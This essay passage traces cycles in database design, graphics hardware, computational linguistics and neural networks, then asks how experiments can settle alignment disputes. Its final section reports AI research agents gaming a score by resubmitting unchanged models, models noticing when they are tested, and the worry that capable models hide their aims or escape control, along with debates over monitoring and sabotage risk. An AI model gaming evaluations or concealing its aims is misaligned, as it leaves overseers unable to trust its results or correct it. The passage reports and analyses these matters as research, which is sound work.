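Stonebraker is not a neutral judge. He led the development of Ingres, one of the first relational systems, and of Postgres, the main prototype for the extended relational model that he and Hellerstein regard as the winner. One of the two ideas they call new also came from that model's supporters. When he co-wrote the comparison with Hadoop, he was chief technology officer of Vertica (KDnuggets, 2009), which made one of the databases tested.

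This bias is most likely to affect the surveys' claims that two designs are "essentially the same". Almost any two databases are alike if described loosely enough, and a supporter of document databases might see important differences where Stonebraker and Pavlo see details. Their account of what rival companies did afterwards is harder to dismiss, because vendors who had told customers to avoid SQL later added it, despite having no wish to prove Stonebraker right. Stonebraker and Pavlo also report disappointing results for their own side. A group of faster relational systems, including one they both helped design, sold poorly because companies found their existing databases good enough.

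Buyers may also have settled the matter for reasons unrelated to the designs. Stonebraker and Hellerstein conclude that "elephants of the marketplace" usually settle technical debates. In their account, the relational side won in the 1980s partly through luck. The VAX, a new minicomputer, sold extremely well, and the leading CODASYL products could not run on it because their makers had written them in the machine language of IBM mainframes. In 1984 IBM announced a relational database for its main mainframe operating system. That ended the debate, made SQL the standard, and displaced QUEL, a rival relational language that may have been better.

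Google's choice of database is good evidence that the relational model did not survive only because switching systems is difficult. Moving a company's data and programs to another system is expensive and risky, which is why many companies still run IMS, and the relational model could have lasted for the same reason even if it were no better than its rivals. But Google had started with non-relational systems and had the money and staff to build whatever it liked. It built Spanner, a relational database with full transactions, and now uses it for many internal applications. The case for transactions and high-level queries is stronger than the case for SQL in particular, which benefits from the number of people who already know it.

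### When changing costs bring a design back

Engineers can also return to an old design without having forgotten anything or trying to advance their careers. The best-known example comes from graphics hardware. On early computers, the main processor drew pictures one point at a time, and the screen went dark whenever the processor did anything else. Designers therefore added a simple device that read a list of points from memory and kept the picture on the screen. They then gave the device commands for repeating a shape, such as a letter, and for calculating the points of a line.

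*On the Design of Display Processors* (1968) describes how T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland kept adding to their display processor until it was almost a complete computer. They then felt they had to give it a simpler processor to help it, and that one began to grow too. They called this cycle the "wheel of reincarnation". The same people repeated it within a single project, so forgetting was not the cause, and each addition seemed to be an improvement. They ended the cycle by deciding that computing power should serve the whole system instead of belonging to the display.

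People still disagree about whether the wheel is turning. In a mailing-list exchange on computer history, the programmer Rob Pike said it had been stuck for about ten years. Ruizendaal (2023), in *Origins of the frame buffer device*, answered that the history of graphics chips shows it turning decade after decade, as circuits built for a few tasks grow into general processors.

A change in price can also bring back a rejected design. A raster display, the kind in every modern screen, stores a value for each dot, so a picture of 512 by 512 dots needs more than 260,000 values. *Digital video display systems and dynamic graphics*, a 1979 paper, explains that these displays had been expensive because of the memory and slow because of the processing. An engineer would have been right to reject them in the 1960s and right to choose them once memory was cheap.

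In his 2014 post, Stonebraker insisted that a database should always send the query to the data rather than the data to the query, because a query takes up a few kilobytes and the data many gigabytes. He therefore favoured designs in which every machine has its own disks. Designs in which many machines share one store had a long record of poor results. But network speeds had been rising much faster than disk speeds, and cloud companies found that keeping storage separate from computing let them add or remove computing power as needed. Ten years later, Stonebraker and Pavlo expected shared storage to dominate, although they still thought it was usually better to do some of the work where the data is.

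They use the same phrase, "what goes around comes around", for this return and for document databases, but the original objection still holds only for document databases. Designers rejected shared storage because networks were too slow, and networks became faster. Cheaper disks make it easier to store a thousand copies of the kettle's weight, but if the weight is wrong, somebody still has to correct every copy.

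## Did language technology and neural networks go in circles?

Computational linguists build programs that process human language, and since the 1950s they have disagreed about where those programs should get their knowledge. Those the field calls rationalists want researchers to work out the rules of grammar and meaning and write them into the program. Empiricists want the program to extract patterns from large collections of text or speech. The majority has changed sides more than once, even though some tests are quick and cheap. For example, anyone with a recording and a correct transcript can count the words a speech recogniser got wrong.

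### Church's pendulum

Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, argued that the field switches between empiricism and rationalism about every twenty years. Empiricists led in the 1950s, when Claude Shannon's information theory was new and behaviourists dominated psychology. Rationalists led in the 1970s, inspired by the linguist Noam Chomsky and by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Empiricists returned in the 1990s, led by groups at IBM and AT&T. Church listed a return to rationalism for the 2010s, with a question mark.

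Chomsky had objected to programs that predict each word from the few words before it. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", a program that uses only the previous two words, "old cabinet", will probably predict "is" instead of "are". Using more words helps, but in a longer sentence the subject can still be too far back. Church and his colleagues did not dispute this. Around 1990, ambitious projects had disappointed their funders, grants were scarce, and text was becoming available in bulk. Church and his colleagues therefore chose easier tasks, such as labelling each word as a noun or a verb, for which the neighbouring words are usually enough. They had wanted only "a seat at the table", but by 2011 Church thought they had left little room for other approaches.

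Church worried most about students. Of three standard textbooks he checked, none mentioned John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive whose 1966 report helped end most American funding for machine translation. Only one mentioned Minsky's criticism of neural networks. Another recommended the book containing that criticism as a good description of the networks, without saying that it attacked them. Church argued that when one generation leaves the losing side out of its textbooks, the next revives or reinvents it. Abbott says much the same about sociologists.

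Church also pointed out weaknesses in his own scheme. A twenty-year rhythm implies that rationalism peaked in the 1930s, but both sides were prominent then. His graph of the field's move to empiricism in recent decades is based on counts of conference papers, but the larger oscillation around it is "drawn to make a point". The people also do not fall neatly into two camps. Pierce, for instance, admired both Shannon and Chomsky, who disagreed about information theory.

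The three periods before his forecast contain only two reversals, which is weak evidence of a rhythm. The 1990s also fit poorly with the part of his argument about forgetting. In 1993 Church and Robert Mercer introduced the new work as a resurgence of "1950s-style" methods, so they knew what they were reviving. The gaps in the textbooks show what students might fail to learn, but they don't show that anyone has reinvented it.

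### A forecast that failed

Church based his forecast on research trends as well as timing. Researchers in machine translation had started with simple statistics and were gradually adding grammar, especially for pairs such as English and Japanese, which have very different word orders. He expected them to use increasingly rich linguistic descriptions, and speech researchers to need theories of stress, which helps listeners tell "politics" from "political". The empiricists would then have taken up the concerns of the side they had beaten, which Abbott calls absorption.

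Deep learning came instead. Its practitioners train neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units, and stack the units in many layers. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, admit that the next generation rebelled, but not in the direction Church had expected. They count the 2010s as the third empiricist period in a list with one rationalist period. By 2021 nearly all papers at the leading conferences used machine learning, and many researchers trained one network to go straight from raw input to final answer, with no linguistic analysis in between. BERT, a widely used language network from 2018, splits "unidirectional" into "un", "idi", "re", "ction" and "al", which no linguist would do.

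The new networks nevertheless dealt with the practical side of Chomsky's objection. In the transformer, a 2017 network design, each word in a passage can directly affect how the network treats any other, so "keys" can influence "are" however many words separate them, without researchers having to write a rule for agreement. Chomsky also held that word statistics cannot explain what people know when they know a language, and a program that predicts words well does not settle whether he was right.

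Church and Liberman now call the pendulum metaphor "unfortunate". They prefer to picture research communities as tribes that move across a changing landscape. Several communities exist at any time, some prosper while others nearly die out, and the next fashion usually starts in one that looks marginal. This picture matches the record better than a pendulum does, but it is much harder to refute, because a large field always has many marginal communities and whatever becomes dominant next will probably have started in one of them.

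### Four points and a straight line

Neural networks had themselves been out of favour, and one of the main objections to them is mathematically precise. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a device that learns to sort things into two classes. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes. Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in *Perceptrons* (1969) that a single unit of this kind cannot learn certain simple functions. The best known is XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

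Church ran into this problem in comments that AT&T's telephone operators had collected. An insult such as "Mickey Mouse" was bad news for AT&T if it referred to the company, but good news if it referred to a competitor. In a simplified version, x₁ is 1 if a comment is an insult and 0 if it is praise, and x₂ is 1 if the comment is about AT&T and 0 if it is about a competitor.

| Comment | x₁ | x₂ | Good news for AT&T? |
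|---|---|---|---|
| Praises a competitor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Praises AT&T | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Insults a competitor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Insults AT&T | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Plotted on a graph, the four comments are the corners of a square, with the two pieces of good news at opposite corners. No straight line has both of them on one side and both pieces of bad news on the other. The algebra gives the same result. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t, so that the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. The four rows then require, in order:

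- 0 ≤ t
- w₂ > t
- w₁ > t
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights and threshold will work.

A hidden layer, a set of units between the inputs and the output, solves this problem. One hidden unit, h₁, can output 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and another, h₂, can output 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. Praise for a competitor activates neither unit, praise for AT&T and an insult to a competitor each activate only h₁, and an insult to AT&T activates both. The output unit gives 1 when h₁ − h₂ > 0.5, which happens only when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. The output unit still separates cases with a straight line, but the two pieces of good news now have the same hidden values, so a line can separate them from the rest.

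A person can choose the weights for two inputs by hand, but a useful network may need millions of weights, and *Perceptrons* was pessimistic about finding a general way to train networks with hidden layers. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart and others popularised in 1986, provided one. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The units need a smooth curve instead of an abrupt threshold, because a small change in a weight usually has no effect on a unit that can only be on or off.

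### Was the revival a return or an answer?

The 1980s revival of neural networks answered the XOR objection. Minsky and Papert's result still holds for single units, but the new networks avoided this limit by no longer relying on single units. Church describes the hidden layer as something like a concession to the critics.

The critics disagreed. In a new edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, Minsky and Papert wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969 and that researchers who did not know the field's history kept repeating old mistakes, in effect accusing the field of cycling. They allowed that some recent discoveries might turn out to be fundamental, but insisted that networks with several layers would be no better than perceptrons at recognising whether a figure is connected (all in one piece). A later textbook dismissed their view as an "incorrect conjecture". Minsky and Papert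 knew the old arguments better than almost anyone and still mistook an important advance for mostly a repetition, so an accusation of cycling made during a revival is weak evidence.

Neural networks then went out of fashion again. In the 1990s many researchers moved to statistical methods, such as support vector machines, that were easier to train and had mathematical guarantees. The networks' second comeback is usually dated to a 2012 contest in which programs sorted photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) interviewed a French vision researcher about the announcement of the results for *La revanche des neurones* ("The Revenge of the Neurons"). The researcher recalled that the best conventional programs got about 27 per cent of the images wrong, and a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group got 17 per cent wrong. When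 someone asked Yann LeCun, who had built similar networks in the 1980s, whether the new ones were fundamentally different, he replied that they were exactly the same.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe the winning network, AlexNet, as almost identical in architecture to one that LeCun built in 1989. But the older network had about 10,000 adjustable values and AlexNet had 60 million. Hinton's students could train it because they used graphics chips designed for video games and had far more labelled pictures, from ImageNet, than earlier researchers. Critics in the 2000s had objected that large networks were too slow and unreliable to train, which was fair until the hardware and data changed. As with raster displays, engineers could reasonably reject the design in one decade and choose it in another.

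Cardon and colleagues place the episode in a longer struggle between two camps. The symbolic camp holds that thinking means manipulating symbols that stand for things, as a logician does. The connectionist camp holds that thinking emerges from many simple operations carried out at once, none of which means anything by itself. In publication data, they find that connectionist work came first, symbolic work dominated from the early 1960s, and connectionist work was clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s. This seems to clash with Church and Liberman, who say that enthusiasm for neural networks faded during the 1990s. Both can be right because Cardon and colleagues compare neural networks only with symbolic methods, and in 1998 neural networks could have been ahead of those but behind statistical methods.

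Cardon and colleagues argue that the connectionists won by changing what an intelligent machine was supposed to do and what data it worked on, not because their model proved more valid. This is persuasive for the contest with symbolic AI, whose founders had wanted machines that reason. It explains less about 2012, because vision researchers had already accepted ImageNet as a fair test and competed on it for two or three years when Hinton's group beat them.

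The losers in 2012 used machine learning and were not logicians either. The interviewee describes them as people who wanted to understand why each part of a program was there, and who had spent ten years refining features, the measurements a program takes from an image before classifying it. They designed these features themselves, whereas Hinton's network learned its own. The old opposition between building knowledge in and learning it from data had reappeared among researchers who favoured learning, as one would expect from Abbott's fractal distinctions.

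### How a shared test preserves gains

Two of these reversals came about through benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a prediction task, a dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring method, and a public ranking. Benchmarking became important through DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the mid-1980s, DARPA was wary of funding speech recognition after years of poor results. Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 people from across the field's history, report that Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed a contest on recordings the competitors had not seen. The group that transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant, but every group had to share its methods.

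In the first contest, in 1987, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University faced a statistical one from the company BBN. The statistical system won narrowly, then won decisively a year later, when five more teams took part. Its method, the hidden Markov model, dated from the 1960s, and linguists had derided it as "dumb engineering" when computers were too slow and data too scarce to show what it could do. The scoring was crude because it counted trivial words as heavily as essential ones. Even so, it settled within two years a question that the two sides had failed to resolve by argument.

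A benchmark also makes it hard to return to an old method. Suppose rule-based programs transcribe 70 words in 100 correctly, statistical programs 80, and neural networks 95. Anyone who wants to revive the rules now has to beat 95. Researchers keep the dataset, the scoring and the best result even when they abandon the method that achieved it, so the ability survives a change of approach even if the ideas behind it do not. Sociologists have no such score to beat when they return to an old framework. Database designers had none either, since each camp could pick the measurements that suited it.

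Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, adds two conditions. He uses the term "frictionless reproducibility" for fields in which researchers share their data, share their code and compete on common challenges. A newcomer can then rerun another laboratory's experiment within minutes and start to improve on it. He thinks progress is noticeably slower where one of the three is missing, as in the film company Netflix's contest, which ended in 2009 and in which most teams did not publish their code. He points out that such challenges had improved the recognition of faces, fingerprints, voices and text for decades before deep learning arrived, using several technologies. This is good evidence that gains can survive changes of method.

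Donoho goes further and suggests that deep learning was replaceable. Researchers later showed that a quite different and more easily explained design could have matched AlexNet's result, and he thinks such a design might have had equally successful descendants if it had received the same funding. Koch and Peterson disagree, saying that the other families of methods could not exploit graphics chips and huge datasets to the same extent. Donoho's example shows that another design could have won in 2012, but neural networks' later success depended on their continuing to improve as they grew, and nobody has invested as much in a rival.

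Statisticians recommend locking the test examples away, because people who can check their score repeatedly will end up fitting their program to the test. Machine learning researchers instead put the examples on the internet, so it is not obvious that benchmarks should be reliable. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they worked when they should not have. Small differences in score deserve little trust. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas above scores, cites evidence that the winner often depends on which test set is used, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gain. A lead of ten percentage points, like AlexNet's, is much harder to attribute to these effects.

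### What a single score leaves out

Koch and Peterson think that, in exchange for speed, the field became an "epistemic monoculture", organised around one line of research and one measure of success. If researchers can publish in the best places only by beating the top score, their safest course is to make a small improvement to the current best method. Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for five kinds of method. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while work on the other methods stagnated.

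They describe the other methods as having effectively faded away because papers on them, though constant in number, make up a shrinking share of a growing field. But researchers who keep publishing on a method at the same rate haven't forgotten it, and millions of data scientists still use some of these older tools.

Benchmarks alone cannot have caused the narrowing either. By Koch and Peterson's own account, several families of methods thrived for about 25 years after the first speech contest. These methods were similarly accurate, so researchers could also weigh how simple a method was, how well they could explain its decisions or how few examples it needed. Many papers used to include a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods learn well from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these curves. Researchers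 stopped weighing these other qualities once one method was far more accurate than the rest and could be improved further by making it larger.

Benchmarks helped an unpopular group gain acceptance before they narrowed the field. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma and says the community might have taken many more years to accept it without benchmarks such as ImageNet. A public score helps outsiders whose methods can already win, but it does little for those whose methods might win after ten years of investment or whose aims it does not measure.

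### Where Abbott and Kuhn fit

Some of this history fits the pattern Abbott describes. Young researchers rebelled against their teachers, and the same opposition reappeared within the winning camp. Old ideas also returned under new names. Church and Liberman list "perceptron", "neural nets", "parallel distributed processing", "connectionism" and "deep learning" as successive labels for versions of one idea. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s for a programme that soon became mainly symbolic, but the public now uses the term mostly for neural networks, the rival approach. Cardon and colleagues quote the computer scientist Michael Jordan's remark that the intellectual agenda of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, now dominates under McCarthy's terminology.

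But Abbott's cycle requires an old position to return without much improvement. When neural networks returned, they could do things that earlier ones could not, and computational linguists kept the abilities they had gained with other methods. In this respect the field's history looks more like Kuhn's revolutions. AlexNet was a paradigm in his narrow sense, a concrete achievement for others to imitate. Small, steady gains on benchmarks followed, which Koch and Peterson compare to normal science.

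The field also had Kuhn losses. The statistical methods of the 1990s came with theorems that bounded their errors, but researchers largely stopped asking for such theorems. In 2017, while accepting an award for earlier work, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because its users could not say why it worked. LeCun replied that sticking to methods that have a theory, when others work better, is like looking for lost keys under the street light. They disagreed about what counts as a solution, much as the followers of Newton and Descartes did over the cause of gravity.

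Neither theory explains the timing. Kuhn expects a crisis before a revolution, but the vision researchers in the eyewitness account were shocked by the 2012 result, and nothing suggests they had lost confidence in their own approach beforehand. Abbott expects newcomers to cross over when the dominant side runs out of easy results, but Hinton and LeCun had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, including years when it did little for their careers. The difference was that computing had become cheaper and data more plentiful, largely for reasons outside the field. Randall Collins's idea that improving instruments bring a field into agreement fits better than either theory.

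Since the rise of large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, some computational linguists have worried that their field has stopped swinging between approaches. Philip Resnik made this complaint when he opened the field's main conference in July 2026. His abstract, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2026), compares the present upheaval with the statistical revolution that began in the mid-1980s, but calls the new one faster and more far-reaching. In the summary printed in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he says the field's corrective swings are "fundamentally broken" because power is concentrated and everyone has converged on methods that need enormous resources. Mark Liberman, who wrote the post, is calmer. When a reader asked whether AI was a passing enthusiasm for linguistics or a real change, he answered "Why not both?"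 and added that people had asked the same about statistical models, formal logic and information theory.

Resnik's complaint is strong by Abbott's standards. Abbott thinks no large part of the range of possible approaches should go unused for long, and rationalists lost the lead in this field during the 1990s and have not regained it. The complaint is weaker by Kuhn's standards, because a field need not keep returning to an approach that solves fewer of its problems. *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (2024) suggests a more modest role for linguists. It accepts that language models write fluently without any component designed for grammar, but argues that linguistic knowledge is still needed to evaluate and interpret the models and to serve languages with little written text. Linguists would then be specialists working alongside engineers, which is closer to Abbott's differentiation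 than to another turn of the cycle.

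## How far can experiments settle disputes in alignment research?

Speech researchers could settle an old argument by counting the words each system got wrong. Alignment researchers have comparable measures for only some of their questions. Alignment is a problem because developers train language models instead of programming their behaviour line by line. The models learn from text and then from ratings of their answers, and what they learn may differ from what the developers wanted. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, for instance, a model may learn to flatter. Developers can observe flattery and train against it. But much of the field's concern is about future systems that could pursue unintended goals and resist correction, and nobody can experiment on those yet.

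### What could show an alignment claim to be wrong?

Claims about alignment differ in what evidence could count against them, and in how soon it could arrive.

| Subject of the claim | Example | Evidence against it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of current models | This training makes a model less likely to drop a correct answer when the user objects | A benchmark score | Hours or days |
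| Methods meant for stronger models | People can use a weak model's judgements to train a much more capable one | Trials on substitutes now, and on the stronger model once somebody builds it | Months or years |
| What makes alignment hard | A capable enough model will tend to hide its aims until nobody can stop it | No single result, though a long record of capable models could change opinions | Possibly too late to help |

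The order resembles Abbott's three layers of social science: recorded facts, generational paradigms and general frameworks. As in sociology, researchers can settle questions of fact without changing anyone's mind about the general frameworks. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. Another good score on a current model would hardly reassure him about future ones, because he already accepts that current models do well.

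The comparison is imperfect for both the most specific results and the most general views. A recorded birth stays true, but a benchmark score describes one version of one model, which its developer may replace within months. Alignment researchers can build on such scores only if they keep the tests and rerun them on each new model. General views about alignment are also more exposed to evidence than Abbott's frameworks. A sociologist can keep Durkheim's axiom about society whatever happens, but someone who expects capable models to hide their aims has made a forecast, and a long run of very capable models that behaved well would count against it. The forecaster could still reply that the models were not yet capable enough or that they were hiding their aims successfully. Experiments can weaken both replies, but only slowly.

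### Ten failures with a score

Progress is fastest where a failure already has a benchmark. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten such failures in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception (making a false statement despite having the correct information), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics chip, and posted the score to a shared forum before trying again.

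The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model answered honestly in 40 per cent of cases before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method closed (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or half, of the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results by a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 0.8 of the gap on one and 0.2 on the other gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Closing nothing on any one benchmark gives zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by improving its score on one and neglecting the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

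The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. For all ten, their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Researchers who measured sycophancy in only one way could therefore report steady gains without learning much about it.

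For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck pushed it up. The result is better evidence for the value of being able to make many attempts easily than for who has better ideas.

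The agents also built on earlier work. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods extended one approach from 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent, and when they removed the shared forum, it fell from 23 to 17 per cent. Each comparison comes from a single run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, with public tests, shared code and a best score to beat, this part of the field seems able to make cumulative progress, as speech recognition did.

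Such progress depends on the scores measuring what they appear to measure. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes three similar projects in which a score often failed to measure what the task was meant to achieve, and people who read the agents' long logs often formed wrong impressions. Models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which weakens any conclusion drawn from their behaviour in tests.

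### Methods for models that nobody has built

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the work being supervised. Researchers cannot test that situation directly, so they have a weak model supervise a stronger one instead. They train the strong model on the weak model's error-prone labels and check whether it outperforms the weak one. They report the "performance gap recovered", which is 1 if the strong model does as well as it would have with correct labels and 0 if it does no better than the weak model. For example, if the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong one would get 80 per cent with correct labels, a result of 70 per cent recovers half the gap.

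In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on this problem. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. That nearly solves the substitute problem on the dataset they used, but it doesn't show how well the substitute represents the real problem. The experimenters could tell which methods worked because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a system that knows more than they do may not have.

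Chen and colleagues came somewhat closer to the real case. They had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 examples that raised the early model's score on the ten failures to 65 per cent. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72 per cent. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, at 156 against 158 on an index of general capability. The experiment shows that a model can help align a near equal, which is useful if each generation aligns the next, but it provides much less evidence about large jumps in capability.

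Whether such a chain would hold depends on how smoothly models change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days. Experiments on those failures would be slow and expensive, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

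### Do experts recognise good work?

Where no benchmark exists, researchers have to rely on judgement. In *TASTE*, an August 2026 study, Baig, Joren and Benton measured how far researchers' judgements agree. They had a language model write 135 proposals for safety experiments and asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

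Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose to 68 per cent only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, and these made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals, using cases where one researcher was confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, narrowly above chance, and no other model did clearly better than chance. This was partly because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had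 prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The figure of 77 per cent can overstate agreement among experts, because Baig and colleagues had selected the pairs for a clear preference. The figure of 53 per cent is more informative about the state of the field, though it probably understates agreement. One model wrote all the proposals, so many may have been similar in quality and hard to rank. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much discussion of alignment, also worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

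Cole found low agreement at the research frontier of the natural sciences too, so low agreement about new proposals would not by itself set alignment apart from them. Because TASTE contains only proposals, it cannot show whether alignment research also has a core of knowledge that researchers agree on.

The reasons for disagreement are a better guide to what experiments could settle. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes. The most common, at 23 per cent, was different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave. Experiments can reduce some of these differences, though not yet those about future AIs. Another 21 per cent came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, as Kuhn says scientists with shared values may do, and more data would not remove those differences. In 17 per cent of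 cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent somebody did not know of relevant earlier work. The last group is small, but a reviewer who doesn't know the earlier work cannot tell whether a proposal repeats it.

Nobody carried out the proposals, either. The 60 and 77 per cent figures both measure agreement with other people's opinions, and a model that scored 100 per cent might only have learned the researchers' shared mistakes.

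### The same conclusion for different reasons

A company deciding whether a model is safe enough to use cannot wait for researchers to agree on a theory of alignment. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. One step in the argument was that severe misalignment it had failed to notice was "very unlikely". Anthropic gave four grounds for this: its experience with earlier models, its experiments deliberately training models to be misaligned, the way it had trained the current models, and its tests of them. It claimed that each ground alone made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reached "very unlikely" by combining them.

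The outside evaluation group METR reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. A fuller investigation might have changed their opinion in either direction.

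Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore fragile, because it depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which grow with each new generation. Once a model is capable enough to do serious harm, both sides will have to rely on the methods they disagree about. The disagreement has also persisted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already accepted that the risk was low while disputing what the tests could detect, and METR (2026) expressed similar doubts in March about the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had dropped the question in between, so this isn't cycling. But in a year of rapid work, Anthropic had not found a test that its reviewers would trust.

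Researchers who combine several weak pieces of evidence can reach a wrong overall judgement, even if no single piece is wrong, when they treat correlated errors as independent. Suppose two checks would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If they fail independently, both miss it one time in a hundred, but if they fail for the same reason, the second check adds nothing and both still miss it one time in ten. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, think that mistakes of this sort could make researchers believe a badly misaligned AI was safe, even if no AI was trying to sabotage the research. They expect errors to be correlated because studies share assumptions and methods, AI research agents share training data, and human researchers share biases.

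More tests of the same sort would not reveal such an error. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compares the problem to aircraft automation in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers had verified that autopilots met their specifications, yet aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked as specified. Only outside researchers, who studied how pilots misunderstand automatic systems, identified what was wrong. The case is encouraging in one respect, because the crashes were evidence that everybody could see and the industry survived to learn from them.

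### Will the decisive evidence come in time?

Feedback on alignment is probably improving. Developers now release new models so often that researchers may be able to partly test a claim about "stronger models" within months. Experiments have also become cheap. Chen and colleagues spent about $4 an hour to run their agents, while they paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

Outsiders also have more access to AI companies than they used to. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outside criticism sometimes has an effect. METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating AI research, then issued an updated review that expected changes to the report. METR had much more access for the August edition, including extensive unpublished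 data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

Pessimists accept most of this but argue that the most important tests come last. If a model is too weak to escape human control, its good behaviour shows little about what a model that could escape would do. The first clear evidence might then be a failure that people cannot reverse. Wegener's supporters waited half a century for the ocean-floor surveys, and geology lost only time, but alignment researchers may not be able to wait as safely.

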